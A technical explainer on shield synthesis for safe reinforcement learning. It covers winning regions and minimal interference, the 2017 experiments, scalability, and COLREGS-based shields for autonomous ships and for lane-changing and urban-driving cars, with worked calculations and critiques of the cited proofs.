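Alshiekh and colleagues prove their shield correct by applying the induction behind every shield to the winning region. From each winning state, at least one action always leads to a winning state, and the shield allows only such actions. The rule automaton can therefore reach its error state only if the abstraction has reached its own error state first, which means that the model was wrong.

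They also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. If the shield blocks action a, then a leads outside the winning region, so some chain of events that the abstraction allows will force a violation within finitely many steps. The observations so far could have come from an environment in which everything the abstraction allows happens with positive probability. In that environment, permitting a would create a positive probability of a violation, no matter what the agent did afterwards. A shield that has to work in every environment that fits the abstraction must therefore block a.

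"Minimal" compares only shields with the same abstraction, and a better abstraction can allow more actions. Suppose the light in the example is green, but the model allows it to turn red without warning. At distance 4 and speed 2, the shield has to forbid accelerating, because the car would be at distance 1 with speed 3 when the light changed. If the model includes an amber phase of one step, during which the car may still cross, the shield can allow accelerating, because the car crosses the line in the next step and the light cannot be red by then.

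Every safety rule that a shield can enforce has a single most permissive shield, a fact that *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) builds on. This is because if two shields are safe, a shield that permits whatever either of them permits is also safe. Liveness rules lack this property. For example, a ship that may pass an island on either side could keep switching between the two routes and never arrive.

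If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won for the agent's player from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues justify this by saying that the agent's side only needs to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. But suppose the car in the example brakes on ice and stays at speed 3. The abstraction excludes this, so the game moves to a state in which every action counts as winning, and a shield built exactly as described stops blocking anything. An engineer would want a fallback for this case, but the method does not supply one.

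### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and has to learn to save energy, while the tank must never overflow or run dry. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and between zero and one litre per second flows out.

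The rule automaton and the abstraction combine into a game with 602 states, including one for "rule broken" and one for "model wrong". The resulting shield enforces two thresholds that were not written into the specification. It does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case six litres flow in while nothing flows out, raising the level to 99 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose three litres after the valve closes before it may open again.

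Their driving experiment is only slightly closer to traffic. A car learns to drive clockwise around a block in a square of 480 by 480 pixels. It moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. It receives the car's position and heading and chooses among eight headings. It gets a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each counterclockwise step. Crashing into a wall brings a penalty and a restart.

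The only rule is not to hit a wall. The shield receives only which side of the car has a wall less than 60 pixels away, not the car's exact position. Sixty pixels is enough room, because a car with these limits can turn parallel to a wall within about 23 pixels. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The road had no other traffic, so the experiment did not test the method in moving surroundings.

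The shields in the other two experiments were just as small. In grid worlds of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 cells, a robot had to visit coloured areas without hitting walls, and in one of the grids it also had to avoid a moving opponent. These shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, an agent steers a submarine and receives only the screen image. The shield uses the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers on board to enforce two rules about when the submarine must surface and when it may not. With the shield, the agent no longer broke the rules, and its score did not change.

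In all four settings, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. This is encouraging, but breaking the rule rarely helps in these tasks. For example, a submarine that runs out of oxygen loses whether or not a rule forbids it.

### Does learning still converge?

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy if they run for long enough. Alshiekh and colleagues show that this guarantee still holds when a shield removes actions, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. Its states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state, and its actions are the ones the shield permits. An algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process therefore converges on this one too.

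For this to work, the agent must see the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank example, when the level is 50 litres and the valve is closed, the agent may open the valve if it closed five seconds ago, but not if it closed one second ago. An agent that sees only the level and the valve would find that the same action sometimes works and sometimes doesn't in what looks like the same situation. The agent doesn't need this extra input if the rule needs no memory and the latest observation determines the state of the abstraction, as in the red-light example.

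A shield that replaces the agent's choice instead of offering a list must also draw the replacement from a probability distribution that does not change over time. The distribution may depend on the current state and on the action the agent proposed. Könighofer and colleagues state more generally in their 2025 overview that corrections and restrictions have to stay the same throughout learning.

The best policy in this argument is the best one that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. The argument also guarantees convergence only for algorithms that already have that guarantee without a shield. Deep Q-networks, like most methods that train neural networks, have no general proof of convergence, so the theorem does not guarantee the good result observed in the driving experiment.

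### Why the problems stay small

Könighofer and colleagues note that the backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game. Each added variable multiplies that size, and therefore the computation time.

For two ships on the open sea, a model that includes only what matters for a collision still needs the relative position (two numbers), the relative heading and both speeds. If each of these five variables has 100 possible values, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations. The automaton for one deadline has 14 safe states, which raises this to 140 billion, and with 49 actions in each state the program has to examine almost seven trillion combinations. Another ship adds four variables and multiplies the total by 100 million. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods handle billions of states, and real applications may need far more.

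Longer formulas have a similar effect. Three rules with this kind of deadline have 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 combinations of counter values, though priorities among the rules can make many of them impossible. In the worst case, the number of automaton states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The standard remedy is to leave out of the model anything that doesn't affect whether the rule is broken. A model for a delivery drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the destination, because neither affects whether the drone hits a building. This is why a shield for *Seaquest* can be tiny even though the agent processes whole images. Leaving things out helps less with rules such as the crossing rule, which refers to the positions, headings and speeds of both ships.

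According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the main obstacle to using shielding is the lack of ready-made software that connects shield computation to the usual learning frameworks. The paper presents TempestPy, a library that makes shields available in Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning environments.

### Cells that are too large

A car's speed and position are continuous, so they have to be divided into cells to make the game finite. Corsi and colleagues use a uniform grid. The abstraction allows a transition from one cell to another if the vehicle could reach the second from some point in the first, under some disturbance within given bounds. A shield for this abstraction is safe for the real vehicle, but the method may fail to find a shield even when one exists.

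In the red-light example, suppose the grid puts speeds 0 and 1 into one cell and speeds 2 and 3 into another. A car that brakes from speed 3 to speed 2 stays in the same cell, so the abstraction doesn't show that it has slowed down. In the abstraction, the car could brake forever without stopping. Every state in the upper cell is therefore dangerous, at any distance from the line, and the shield has to keep the car out of it. A car in the lower cell might be at speed 1, where accelerating would take it into the upper cell, so the shield must forbid accelerating anywhere in the lower cell. As a result, a car that is standing still can never start, which makes the shield safe but useless.

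Smaller cells solve this problem but cost time. Corsi and colleagues measured the cost for a simulated robot with three state variables, namely two for position and one for heading:

| Cell size (position, position, heading) | Building the abstraction | Computing the shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

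Making the cells 40% shorter in position and a third shorter in heading increases the total time about sixfold for a single slow robot among stationary obstacles.

### Shields that adapt at run time

Corsi and colleagues focused mainly on a different problem. Their robot crosses unknown terrain and sees obstacles only when they are close, so the set of forbidden positions changes as it moves. An ordinary shield is valid for only one fixed set. Even on the coarsest grid, the robot's field of view has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, any of which might contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every combination would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. Solving a new game from scratch after every step is possible but slow.

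For their dynamic shield, the program computes one shield per cell before the robot starts, assuming that the cell contains an obstacle. When the robot sees obstacles in several cells, the program keeps only the actions that all the shields for those cells permit. This can leave some states without any action. For example, one obstacle may force the robot to pass on the right while another forces it to pass on the left. The program therefore marks such states as dangerous and runs the backward computation again. This is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already removed most of the bad transitions.

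Corsi and colleagues prove that the combined shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch on the same grid. Their proof uses the fact that any shield that avoids all the obstacles also avoids each one, so it can permit only actions that every individual shield permits.

The robot could still get into danger at the edge of its view, so the shield treats everything beyond the edge as forbidden. If the new view yields no valid shield for the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old shield until a later view does. The proof that this always leaves a safe action assumes that no obstacle moves.

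In 70 random navigation tasks, adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it. But the simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the slower adaptations take far too long for real-time use. The robot also sometimes got stuck. For ships and cars, the bigger problem is the assumption that nothing else moves. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

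### Shields for formulas with numbers

Classical shields accept only true-or-false propositions, so an engineer who wants a rule about distances must divide the distances into cells by hand. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from formulas that contain numerical comparisons, and a program works out which distinctions matter.

They explain it with an example about whole numbers. The surroundings choose a number x in each step and the agent answers with a number y, subject to two rules:

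- If x is below 10, then y must be above 9 in the next step.
- If x is 10 or more, then y must be at most x in the same step.

The program replaces each comparison ("x < 10", "y > 9", "y ≤ x") with a true-or-false variable. It then determines which combinations of these variables the agent can bring about for a given x. All values of x from 10 upwards give the agent one set of options, and all values up to 8 give it another. The value 9 is a separate case, since no y can then be at most 9 and also greater than x. The infinitely many values of x thus fall into three groups, which makes the game finite without a manually chosen grid. An ordinary solver can then solve the game. While the shield is running, a second program converts the solver's true-or-false answer back into a concrete number.

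Suppose the surroundings set x to 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10 over five steps, and the agent answers with y values of 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers are fine. In the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and it must be at most 10 because x is now 10. The agent's 11 is too high, so the shield replaces it with 10, the only number that satisfies both rules. If several corrections are possible, the program can pick the one closest to the agent's proposal.

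Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shields with an earlier method by Wu and colleagues (2019) on the same 13 specifications. Their shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce the final output, while the earlier method took 0.557. Their approach works for any kind of arithmetic in which a program can always decide formulas of a certain form, including linear arithmetic over whole numbers or real numbers. But real vehicles usually have nonlinear dynamics, and controlling nonlinear systems under temporal logic is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case.

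In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to robots with continuous states and actions. A shield is realizable if it has a safe action available in every situation, which is the winning-region condition again. They check this before deployment, so the shield cannot be left without a safe action partway through a task.

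A shield of this kind may have to solve formulas at every step instead of looking up the answer in a table, and this takes time. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the delay in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using five trained policies that steer an agent past obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world. The shield eliminated all collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of the agents' actions, but it made the agents 31 to 40 times slower. To reduce the delay, they first analyse the trained neural network to find the regions of its input in which it provably behaves safely, then switch the shield on only outside those regions. This saves time in operation but does not help during training, because every update changes the network and would require a new analysis.

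For two ships under the COLREGS, a complete table is infeasible unless its cells are very coarse. Instead of using a table, the shield can examine, at each decision, only the states that the vehicle could reach from its current one. This set is much smaller, but each prediction must end in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely.

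## How can a ship's actions be checked against the collision rules?

Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that checking actions during the voyage also removes the need to verify the policy in advance for every possible traffic situation.

Krasowski and Althoff's program splits this check into two parts. One tracks which collision rule applies to the ego vessel. The other searches for actions that comply with that rule, using continuous positions and speeds rather than a grid.

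### Two models of a ship

The ego vessel's state consists of its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v. The agent sets the acceleration a and the turning rate ω, and the state changes at these rates:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω, dv/dt = a

This model has no drift, wind or current, so the ship always moves in the direction its bow points. Given a sequence of actions, the program can calculate where the ship will be at any later time.

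It can't do this for the other vessel, because it doesn't know what the other crew will do. For predictions that must cover everything the crew might do, Krasowski and Althoff use a cruder model, a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to 0.045 metres per second squared and never exceeds 10 metres per second. Such a point can stop and move off sideways, which no container ship can do. Krasowski explains that such simple models are quick to compute with. They can also cover many different vessels at once, even when few recorded tracks are available.

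The method assumes two power-driven vessels on the open sea, with no traffic separation zones or fixed obstacles. It also assumes that the ego vessel measures the other's state without error and that no collision rule applies at the start. The method is limited to two vessels because, with three, a ship may have to hold its course for one and turn for another, and the COLREGS have no rule for resolving this conflict. Müller and colleagues still worked with two vessels in late 2025.

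### The statechart

A statechart is a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them. This one has six states, five for normal operation and a sixth for emergencies.

| State | Begins when | Ends when | Actions left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | the voyage starts, or a duty ends | a duty begins | every ordinary combination of acceleration and turning rate |
| Stand-on | the other vessel is overtaking, or crossing from the left, on a collision course | this is no longer true | one: hold course and speed |
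| Head-on | a head-on encounter is about to begin and will last | the ships are no longer on a collision course | verified turns to the right |
| Crossing | the same, for a vessel crossing from the right | the same | verified turns to the right |
| Overtaking | the same, when the ego vessel is overtaking | the same | verified turns to one side |
| Emergency | the other vessel could soon reach the ego vessel's path | the other vessel is behind, moving away and far enough off | one: the emergency manoeuvre |

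An emergency interrupts any of the other five states. The stand-on state begins as soon as its predicate is true, without the 60-second prediction that the give-way states require.

Suppose a ship comes from the left on a collision course. The statechart moves to "stand-on", and the agent can only hold its course and speed. If the other crew gives way, the ships are no longer on a collision course, the statechart returns to "no conflict", and the agent may steer freely again. If the other crew does nothing, the ships get closer until the emergency condition is met, and a fixed program takes over the steering.

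### Why following the statechart satisfies the rulebook

The first theorem in Krasowski and Althoff's paper states that the statechart, started in "no conflict", satisfies the rulebook. The proof checks the rules in order of priority:

- **At the start** no rule applies, by assumption.
- **The emergency rule** requires an emergency manoeuvre from the moment an emergency arises until it is resolved. The statechart enters and leaves the emergency state at exactly these moments. The lower rules do not apply in the meantime, so leaving their states early breaks nothing.
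- **The give-way rules** have equal rank, and once one of them applies, the others are suspended until the collision course ends. The statechart stays in the matching state for that long, unless an emergency interrupts.
- **The stand-on rule** applies as long as its predicate is true. If the predicate becomes false while the ships are still on a collision course, the ego vessel has acquired a give-way duty, which has priority, and the statechart moves to the state for that duty.

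The proof also depends on the result that two given ships can be in only one kind of encounter at a time. Otherwise the statechart might have to be in two states at once.

This theorem shows only that the diagram matches the formulas and their priorities, not that a ship can carry out the manoeuvres. The diagram also has no deadlines, so the search for manoeuvres has to supply them.

One step of the proof is also overstated. In that step, the statechart is said to enter an encounter state whenever a collision course arises, but the supporting result shows only that *at most* one encounter predicate is true, and sometimes none is. Suppose the other ship is 3 kilometres dead ahead, and its heading is 15 degrees off the exact opposite of the first ship's. Both ships are 175 metres long and sail at 5 metres per second. They count as being on a collision course, but the encounter is not head-on,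 because the tolerance is 5 degrees, and it isn't a crossing or an overtaking either, so the statechart stays in "no conflict". The theorem still holds, since no rule applies and so none is broken, and the emergency check still protects the ship.

### Detecting an emergency

The collision-course predicate assumes that both vessels hold course and speed, so it doesn't help if the other vessel suddenly turns towards the ego vessel. To detect emergencies, Krasowski and Althoff use set-based prediction, an idea from research on road traffic, which computes a region containing every position the other vessel could reach within a given time. There is an emergency if, at any time in the next 180 seconds, this region overlaps the area that the ego vessel would occupy if it held course and speed.

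How large is the region for a vessel that is now moving at 5 metres per second? If it holds its speed, it travels 5 × 180 = 900 metres. If it accelerates as hard as the model allows, it reaches the cap of 10 metres per second after 5/0.045 ≈ 111 seconds. By then it has travelled

5 × 111.1 + ½ × 0.045 × 111.1² ≈ 833 metres.

In the remaining 69 seconds it covers another 689 metres, for a total of about 1,522 metres. It can therefore end up about 620 metres ahead of where it would have been at constant speed.

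The other directions are simpler because the speed cap doesn't matter there. A constant acceleration a shifts the vessel by ½at² from where it would otherwise have been, which is 729 metres after 180 seconds.

| Time | Position at constant speed | Farthest forward | Least far forward | Farthest to either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 300 m | 381 m | 219 m | 81 m |
| 120 s | 600 m | 922 m | 276 m | 324 m |
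| 180 s | 900 m | 1,522 m | 171 m | 729 m |

The region is a disc around the position the ship would reach at constant speed, slightly flattened at the front by the speed cap. Its radius grows with the square of the prediction time, so without the cap, doubling that time would make the region roughly four times as wide.

The program then enlarges the region to cover the hull at every heading the vessel could have by then. After 111 seconds, the model vessel could have stopped and set off in any direction, so every heading is possible. For a ship 175 metres long, this adds about 88 metres on all sides.

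The program compares the two vessels at matching times. If the ego vessel passes a point after 30 seconds and the other vessel could not reach that point before 150 seconds, there is no overlap. The program also computes the other vessel's region for whole time intervals, not just single moments, because, as Krasowski notes, a vehicle keeps moving between the moments when a computer samples it. Two ships approaching each other, each at 5 metres per second, get 100 metres closer in a ten-second step.

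The check is cautious. If two 175-metre ships meet head-on at 5 metres per second each, the emergency begins when they are about 2.6 kilometres apart. That distance includes 1,522 metres for the other vessel, 900 metres for the ego vessel and the rest for the hulls. Two such ships sailing side by side at the same speed, 800 metres apart, also count as being in an emergency, although they would never meet if both held their course.

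The prediction is not cautious in every respect. Krasowski and Althoff say that the limits on the point model must be chosen so that it covers what vessels really do. A ship moving at speed v and turning at rate ω accelerates sideways by v × ω. At 5 metres per second and 0.012 radians per second, one of the ego vessel's ordinary turning rates, this is 0.06 metres per second squared, above the limit of 0.045. Another vessel that made the same turn could therefore leave the predicted region.

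### Three emergency manoeuvres

In an emergency, the ego vessel must minimise the risk of collision. A car can often brake to a stop where it is safe to remain, and formal methods for cars use this. The COLREGS define no such safe state for ships, so Krasowski and Althoff designed a controller that they consider appropriate, which distinguishes three cases.

**The other vessel is ahead and coming towards the ego vessel.** This case applies if the other vessel is within 45 degrees of the ego vessel's bow and its heading is within 45 degrees of the opposite of the ego vessel's heading. The ego vessel turns 90 degrees to the left or right, depending on the other vessel's position and heading, because steering for the water behind the other vessel would lead straight towards it. At the highest turning rate, 0.03 radians per second, the turn takes about 52 seconds. If the emergency continues after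 the ego vessel has moved more than three of the other vessel's lengths from where it started, the controller switches to the standard manoeuvre described below.

If the other vessel is almost directly behind and still fairly far away, a short acceleration may be enough, and circling round behind the other vessel would be a long detour. The ego vessel accelerates by 0.048 metres per second squared for 60 seconds and then holds its new speed. This makes it 2.9 metres per second faster and takes it 432 metres farther in 180 seconds than its original speed would have. The controller uses this option only if the set-based prediction shows that the extra speed removes every overlap.

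In all other cases, the ego vessel performs the standard manoeuvre, steering for a point behind the other vessel's stern. The other vessel is moving away from that point, so the two paths separate.

In an emergency the ship may use its full abilities, which Krasowski and Althoff set at 0.24 metres per second squared and 0.03 radians per second. In normal operation the agent is limited to 0.048 and 0.018. In the first version of their paper, Krasowski and Althoff describe the steering in words: the ship turns roughly towards the target point and then sails to it at about 6 metres per second. The later version gives the equations. They use a Lyapunov function, a measure of error that a controller tries to drive to zero. For the heading it is

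V = 1 − cos² φ,

where φ is the angle between the bow and the direction to the desired point. As long as V is above 0.3, which for a point ahead of the ship means that φ is more than about 33 degrees, the ship only turns and doesn't change its speed.

According to the paper's text, the emergency is over when the other vessel is behind the ego vessel, moving away from it, and more than two ego-vessel lengths (350 metres) away. The printed formula reverses the distance inequality, so taken literally it would let an emergency end only while the ships are within 350 metres of each other. The angles printed for "behind" describe the half-circle in front of the ship. Both errors look like misprints, since the explanation next to the formula is clear.

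The test for "moving away" causes a different problem because it requires the two headings to be at least 90 degrees apart. A ship that follows the ego vessel on the same heading never meets this condition, however far it falls back. So if the ego vessel escapes from such a ship by accelerating, the statechart stays in the emergency state until one of the ships turns.

### Searching for a give-way manoeuvre

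In the three give-way states, the program has to find manoeuvres that satisfy the rule and determine which actions can start them. It first sets the direction of the turn, which is right in head-on and crossing encounters. Overtaking is lawful on either side, so Krasowski and Althoff add a rule to choose one. If the other vessel's heading points farther to the right than the ego vessel's, the ego vessel turns left. Otherwise, it turns right.

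The program builds manoeuvres from segments of 40 seconds, with the same acceleration and turning rate throughout each segment. The first segment must already contain the required turn of 20 degrees, or 0.349 radians. This rules out one of the three turning rates:

| Turning rate | Turn after 40 seconds | Allowed as a first segment? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 rad/s | 0.24 rad = 13.8° | no |
| 0.012 rad/s | 0.48 rad = 27.5° | yes |
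| 0.018 rad/s | 0.72 rad = 41.3° | yes |

(The paper prints the lowest rate as 0.06. That must be a misprint for 0.006, because 0.06 is twice the ship's maximum and does not fit the even spacing of the other values.)

For each candidate turn, the program then searches as follows:

1. It simulates the first segment and tests the result. A manoeuvre passes if the ships are no longer on a collision course at the end and the areas they occupy never overlap on the way. For this test the program enlarges the other vessel's area by a safety margin of two ship lengths.
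2. If the manoeuvre fails, the program adds another segment. The ship can continue the same turn, or stop turning and either hold its speed or accelerate.
3. It tests all the extended manoeuvres. If at least one passes, the search ends. If none does, the program returns to step 2.
4. It gives up on the candidate if no manoeuvre of 200 seconds, or five segments, passes.

The statechart has no deadlines, but the limits on the search enforce them. Every candidate manoeuvre completes its 20-degree turn in the first 40 of the 130 seconds allowed, and the longest one the program considers lasts 200 seconds, which is the time limit for ending the collision course.

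The search stays small because once a ship stops turning, it can't turn again or change its acceleration in later segments. With four choices for the acceleration (zero and the three positive values), there is one manoeuvre with one segment, five with two, nine with three, 13 with four and 17 with five. Each candidate therefore needs at most 45 tests. If the ship could choose freely among the five options in every segment after the first, there would be 625 manoeuvres with five segments alone. The restriction means the program may miss a manoeuvre that would have complied, such as turning, sailing straight for a while and then turning again.

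### A crossing worked through

For example, suppose two 175-metre ships will collide in 400 seconds if neither changes course or speed. The ego vessel is sailing north at 4 metres per second and is 1,600 metres from the crossing point. The other ship is approaching from the right at 6 metres per second and is 2,400 metres from that point.

To end the collision course, the ego vessel's velocity relative to the other ship must point far enough to one side of it. How far depends on the distance, because the circle around the other ship looks wider from close up. With a radius of three ship lengths, or 525 metres, the calculation gives:

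| Manoeuvre | Total turn | Angle between relative velocity and other ship | Angle needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 rad/s for 40 s | 41° | 15.4° | 11.8° | passes |
| 0.012 rad/s for 40 s | 27.5° | 9.9° | 11.8° | fails |
| 0.012 rad/s for 40 s, then straight on for 40 s | 27.5° | 11.5° | 13.6° | fails |
| 0.012 rad/s for 80 s | 55° | 22.8° | 13.7° | passes |

The sharper turn is enough by itself. The gentler one satisfies the 20-degree requirement but leaves the ships on a collision course, so the program extends it. The only extension that works is to continue the turn. Sailing straight on doesn't help, and neither does accelerating at the highest ordinary rate, which takes the ego vessel towards the crossing point faster.

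Both turning rates therefore enter the verified action set. If the agent picks 0.018, the encounter is over after 40 seconds. If it picks 0.012, it has to keep turning for another 40 seconds and ends up 55 degrees off its original course. In general, the agent commits to its choice for at least one segment. If the ship is still on a collision course after that, the agent may choose only among continuations that the program has already verified.

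In this part of the method, Krasowski and Althoff also test speeds within 1 metre per second of the ego vessel's current speed. This makes the verdict less sensitive to small changes in speed and does not change any results in the table.

### Why the two predictions differ

The manoeuvre search and the emergency check predict the other vessel's motion differently because the predictions have different purposes. The search assumes that the vessel holds its course and speed, while the emergency check assumes that it might do almost anything.

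The give-way rules assume that both crews comply. In a crossing or an overtaking, the other vessel is the stand-on vessel, so the law requires it to hold its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, the other vessel should also turn right. Assuming that it sails straight on is then cautious, because the ego vessel has to turn far enough to end the collision course without help.

If the search had to allow for every motion the point model permits, it would hardly ever find a manoeuvre. The other vessel's region would extend almost 900 metres to each side after 200 seconds and keep growing. No turn could rule out a later collision, because the model vessel can reach 10 metres per second and could always chase the ego vessel, which can reach only 9.5. The shield would then be unable to verify any action, which is also why "no collision, ever" is unusable as a rule for cars.

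The emergency check runs throughout normal operation so that it can detect when the other crew doesn't behave as the search assumed. But a proper give-way manoeuvre must not set it off. For example, when two 175-metre ships meet head-on at 5 metres per second each, the give-way duty begins at a distance of about 4.2 kilometres and the emergency would begin at 2.6 kilometres, which leaves 160 seconds to act. A turn at 0.012 radians per second ends the collision course in one 40-second segment. If both ships then hold their course, they pass about 950 metres apart. The emergency region reaches 729 metres from the other vessel's expected position and the two hulls add 175 metres, for a total of about 900 metres, so the manoeuvre clears the emergency check by only about 50 metres.

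The example suggests that the hand-tuned parameters leave little room for change. If the prediction for emergencies covered a somewhat longer time, or the give-way duty started somewhat later, the ship would enter the emergency state in the middle of a correct manoeuvre.

### The second theorem

The shield offers the agent only the actions that belong to the current state of the statechart. The second theorem in the paper states that this restriction ensures legal safety as the rulebook defines it, because every action in the restricted set complies with the rules. Krasowski and Althoff prove it one state at a time:

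- In "no conflict", no rule applies, so every ordinary action complies. Seven accelerations and seven turning rates give 49 of them. (The paper gives 49 as the total including the emergency action, but these numbers add up to 50.)
- In "stand-on", holding course and speed is the only action, and it is what the rule requires.
- In the give-way states, the search has verified every available action as the start of a compliant manoeuvre.
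- In "emergency", the only action is the one that the emergency controller computes.

The argument for the emergency state is weaker than the others. The rule requires an emergency manoeuvre, which Krasowski and Althoff define as whatever their controller does, so the ship complies by definition. Their formula also uses "until", which requires the emergency to end eventually, but the proof does not show that it will.

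The guarantee also requires a verified action in every next state. This holds for "no conflict", "stand-on" and "emergency", where an action exists whatever the other vessel does. In a give-way state, the search can fail for every candidate turn and return an empty set. According to the paper, when the set is empty, the ego vessel is the stand-on vessel and holds its course and speed. Holding course and speed is right for a stand-on vessel, but a give-way vessel that found no manoeuvre would keep sailing towards the other ship until the emergency check took over.

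## How are the actions of a learning car checked?

A car that finds no verified manoeuvre can stop, whereas Krasowski and Althoff's ship has nowhere safe to wait. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car stops in less than four seconds and about 56 metres. Under legal safety, it can then stay still in its lane because the drivers behind have a duty not to hit it.

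A shield for a car keeps a fallback ready so that the agent always has a verified action. The shield approves a manoeuvre only if the car can finish it in a state that it can maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill. While the car drives, the shield searches for the next manoeuvre. If none passes, the car uses a fallback that the shield has already verified.

Lanes also make the calculation easier. Vehicles in a lane have a fixed order, so whether one is safe behind another depends on the distance between them and their speeds. But an agent in city traffic may have to account for several cars approaching the same junction and choose an action every 0.4 seconds, whereas the ship dealt with one other vessel and chose an action every ten seconds.

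### Changing lanes on a motorway

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) let an agent choose between changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane and staying in its lane. If none of these three actions passes the check, a fourth action, the fallback, takes over. It is a cruise controller with its own safety proof.

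For each manoeuvre, the program goes through these steps:

1. It applies set-based prediction to the surrounding vehicles, using a tool called SPOT. The tool takes into account the vehicles' physical limits and some traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a motorway.
2. It generates possible paths for the ego vehicle up to 2.7 seconds ahead. A lane change takes two seconds.
3. It adds full braking to the end of each path. The car never drives this part, which serves only to test whether it could still stop safely.
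4. It approves the manoeuvre if some path stays clear of the predicted positions throughout and ends in a state from which the car can remain safe.

The prediction has to allow for a wide range of movements by other vehicles. A vehicle ahead travelling at a constant speed of 30 metres per second covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds. If it brakes at 11.5 metres per second squared, the limit in this study, it stops after 39 metres. The ego vehicle's path must be safe in both cases.

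The same limit applies to the ego vehicle's brakes. Together with a reaction time of 0.32 seconds, it reduces the safe distance in the earlier example (driving at 30 metres per second behind a car at 25) from 32 metres to about 22. No ordinary car brakes that hard on a wet road, so the proof would need different values to apply to a real car in rain.

The traffic came from highD, a dataset with 5.1 hours of recordings from six places on German motorways. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff removed one car from each scene of about 12.5 seconds, put the agent in its place, and set the car's final position as the goal. They trained two kinds of neural network, of which one retains information from earlier steps, and tested them on scenes not used in training:

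| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, network with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No shield, network without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Shield, network with memory | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Shield, network without memory | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The collision figures include only crashes that the ego vehicle caused. The other cars replay recorded tracks and don't react, so one of them may run into the back of an ego vehicle that drives more slowly than the original driver did. Excluding such crashes is right for a claim of legal safety, but the figures don't measure how often a shielded car would be hit in real traffic.

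The shielded agents also never broke the safe-distance rule, but the human drivers in the recordings did. The human drivers and all four agents had nearly the same average speed, so the shield did not noticeably slow the car.

The agents depended on the shield, however. When Krasowski, Wang and Althoff switched it off after training, the agents collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenes, far more often than agents that had never had one. The shielded agents had not experienced dangerous situations in training, so they had not learned to handle them. The check also slowed training by a factor of 16, according to the paper, although the times it gives per training step (5.46 seconds with the check and 0.112 without) differ by a factor of almost 50.

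### Braking sets for city streets

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) extends the method to city traffic, which adds junctions. The agent combines three lane choices, three directions at the next junction and seven accelerations, which gives 63 actions plus the fallback.

For driving within a lane, the shield uses the invariably safe braking set. Let s be the car's position along the lane and v its speed. The state belongs to the set if

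- s ≤ s_j − Δ_safe(v, b_j) for every vehicle b_j ahead and every position s_j that the vehicle might occupy at that time, where Δ_safe is the safe distance,
- v is within the speed limit, and
- s lies on the stretch of road under consideration.

Why is it enough to stay in this set? Take the simplest case, with no reaction time and the same maximum deceleration a for both cars. Let g be the gap and v_f the speed of the car in front. The margin

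m = g + v_f²/(2a) − v²/(2a)

is zero or more exactly when the gap is at least the safe distance. Now let the ego vehicle brake at a while the car in front brakes at some rate b, which can't exceed a. The gap changes at the rate v_f − v, the second term at −v_f·b/a, and the third at +v. Together:

dm/dt = (v_f − v) − v_f·b/a + v = v_f·(1 − b/a) ≥ 0

So the margin never shrinks while the ego vehicle brakes, whatever the driver in front does. A collision would require the gap to reach zero while the ego vehicle is faster, which would make m negative. A car in the set can therefore always stay in it by braking. The same reasoning applies to the winning region in the red-light example, with a stop line instead of a moving car.

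Using a shared limit a also avoids the problem with the lorry. If the lorry in front can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, the formula still uses this study's limit of 8, so it gives a larger gap than the lorry's real stopping distance would require. But the argument fails if the car in front can brake harder than a, or if the ego vehicle cannot brake as hard as a.

To change lanes, the car's whole planned path must lie in the braking sets of both the old and the new lane.

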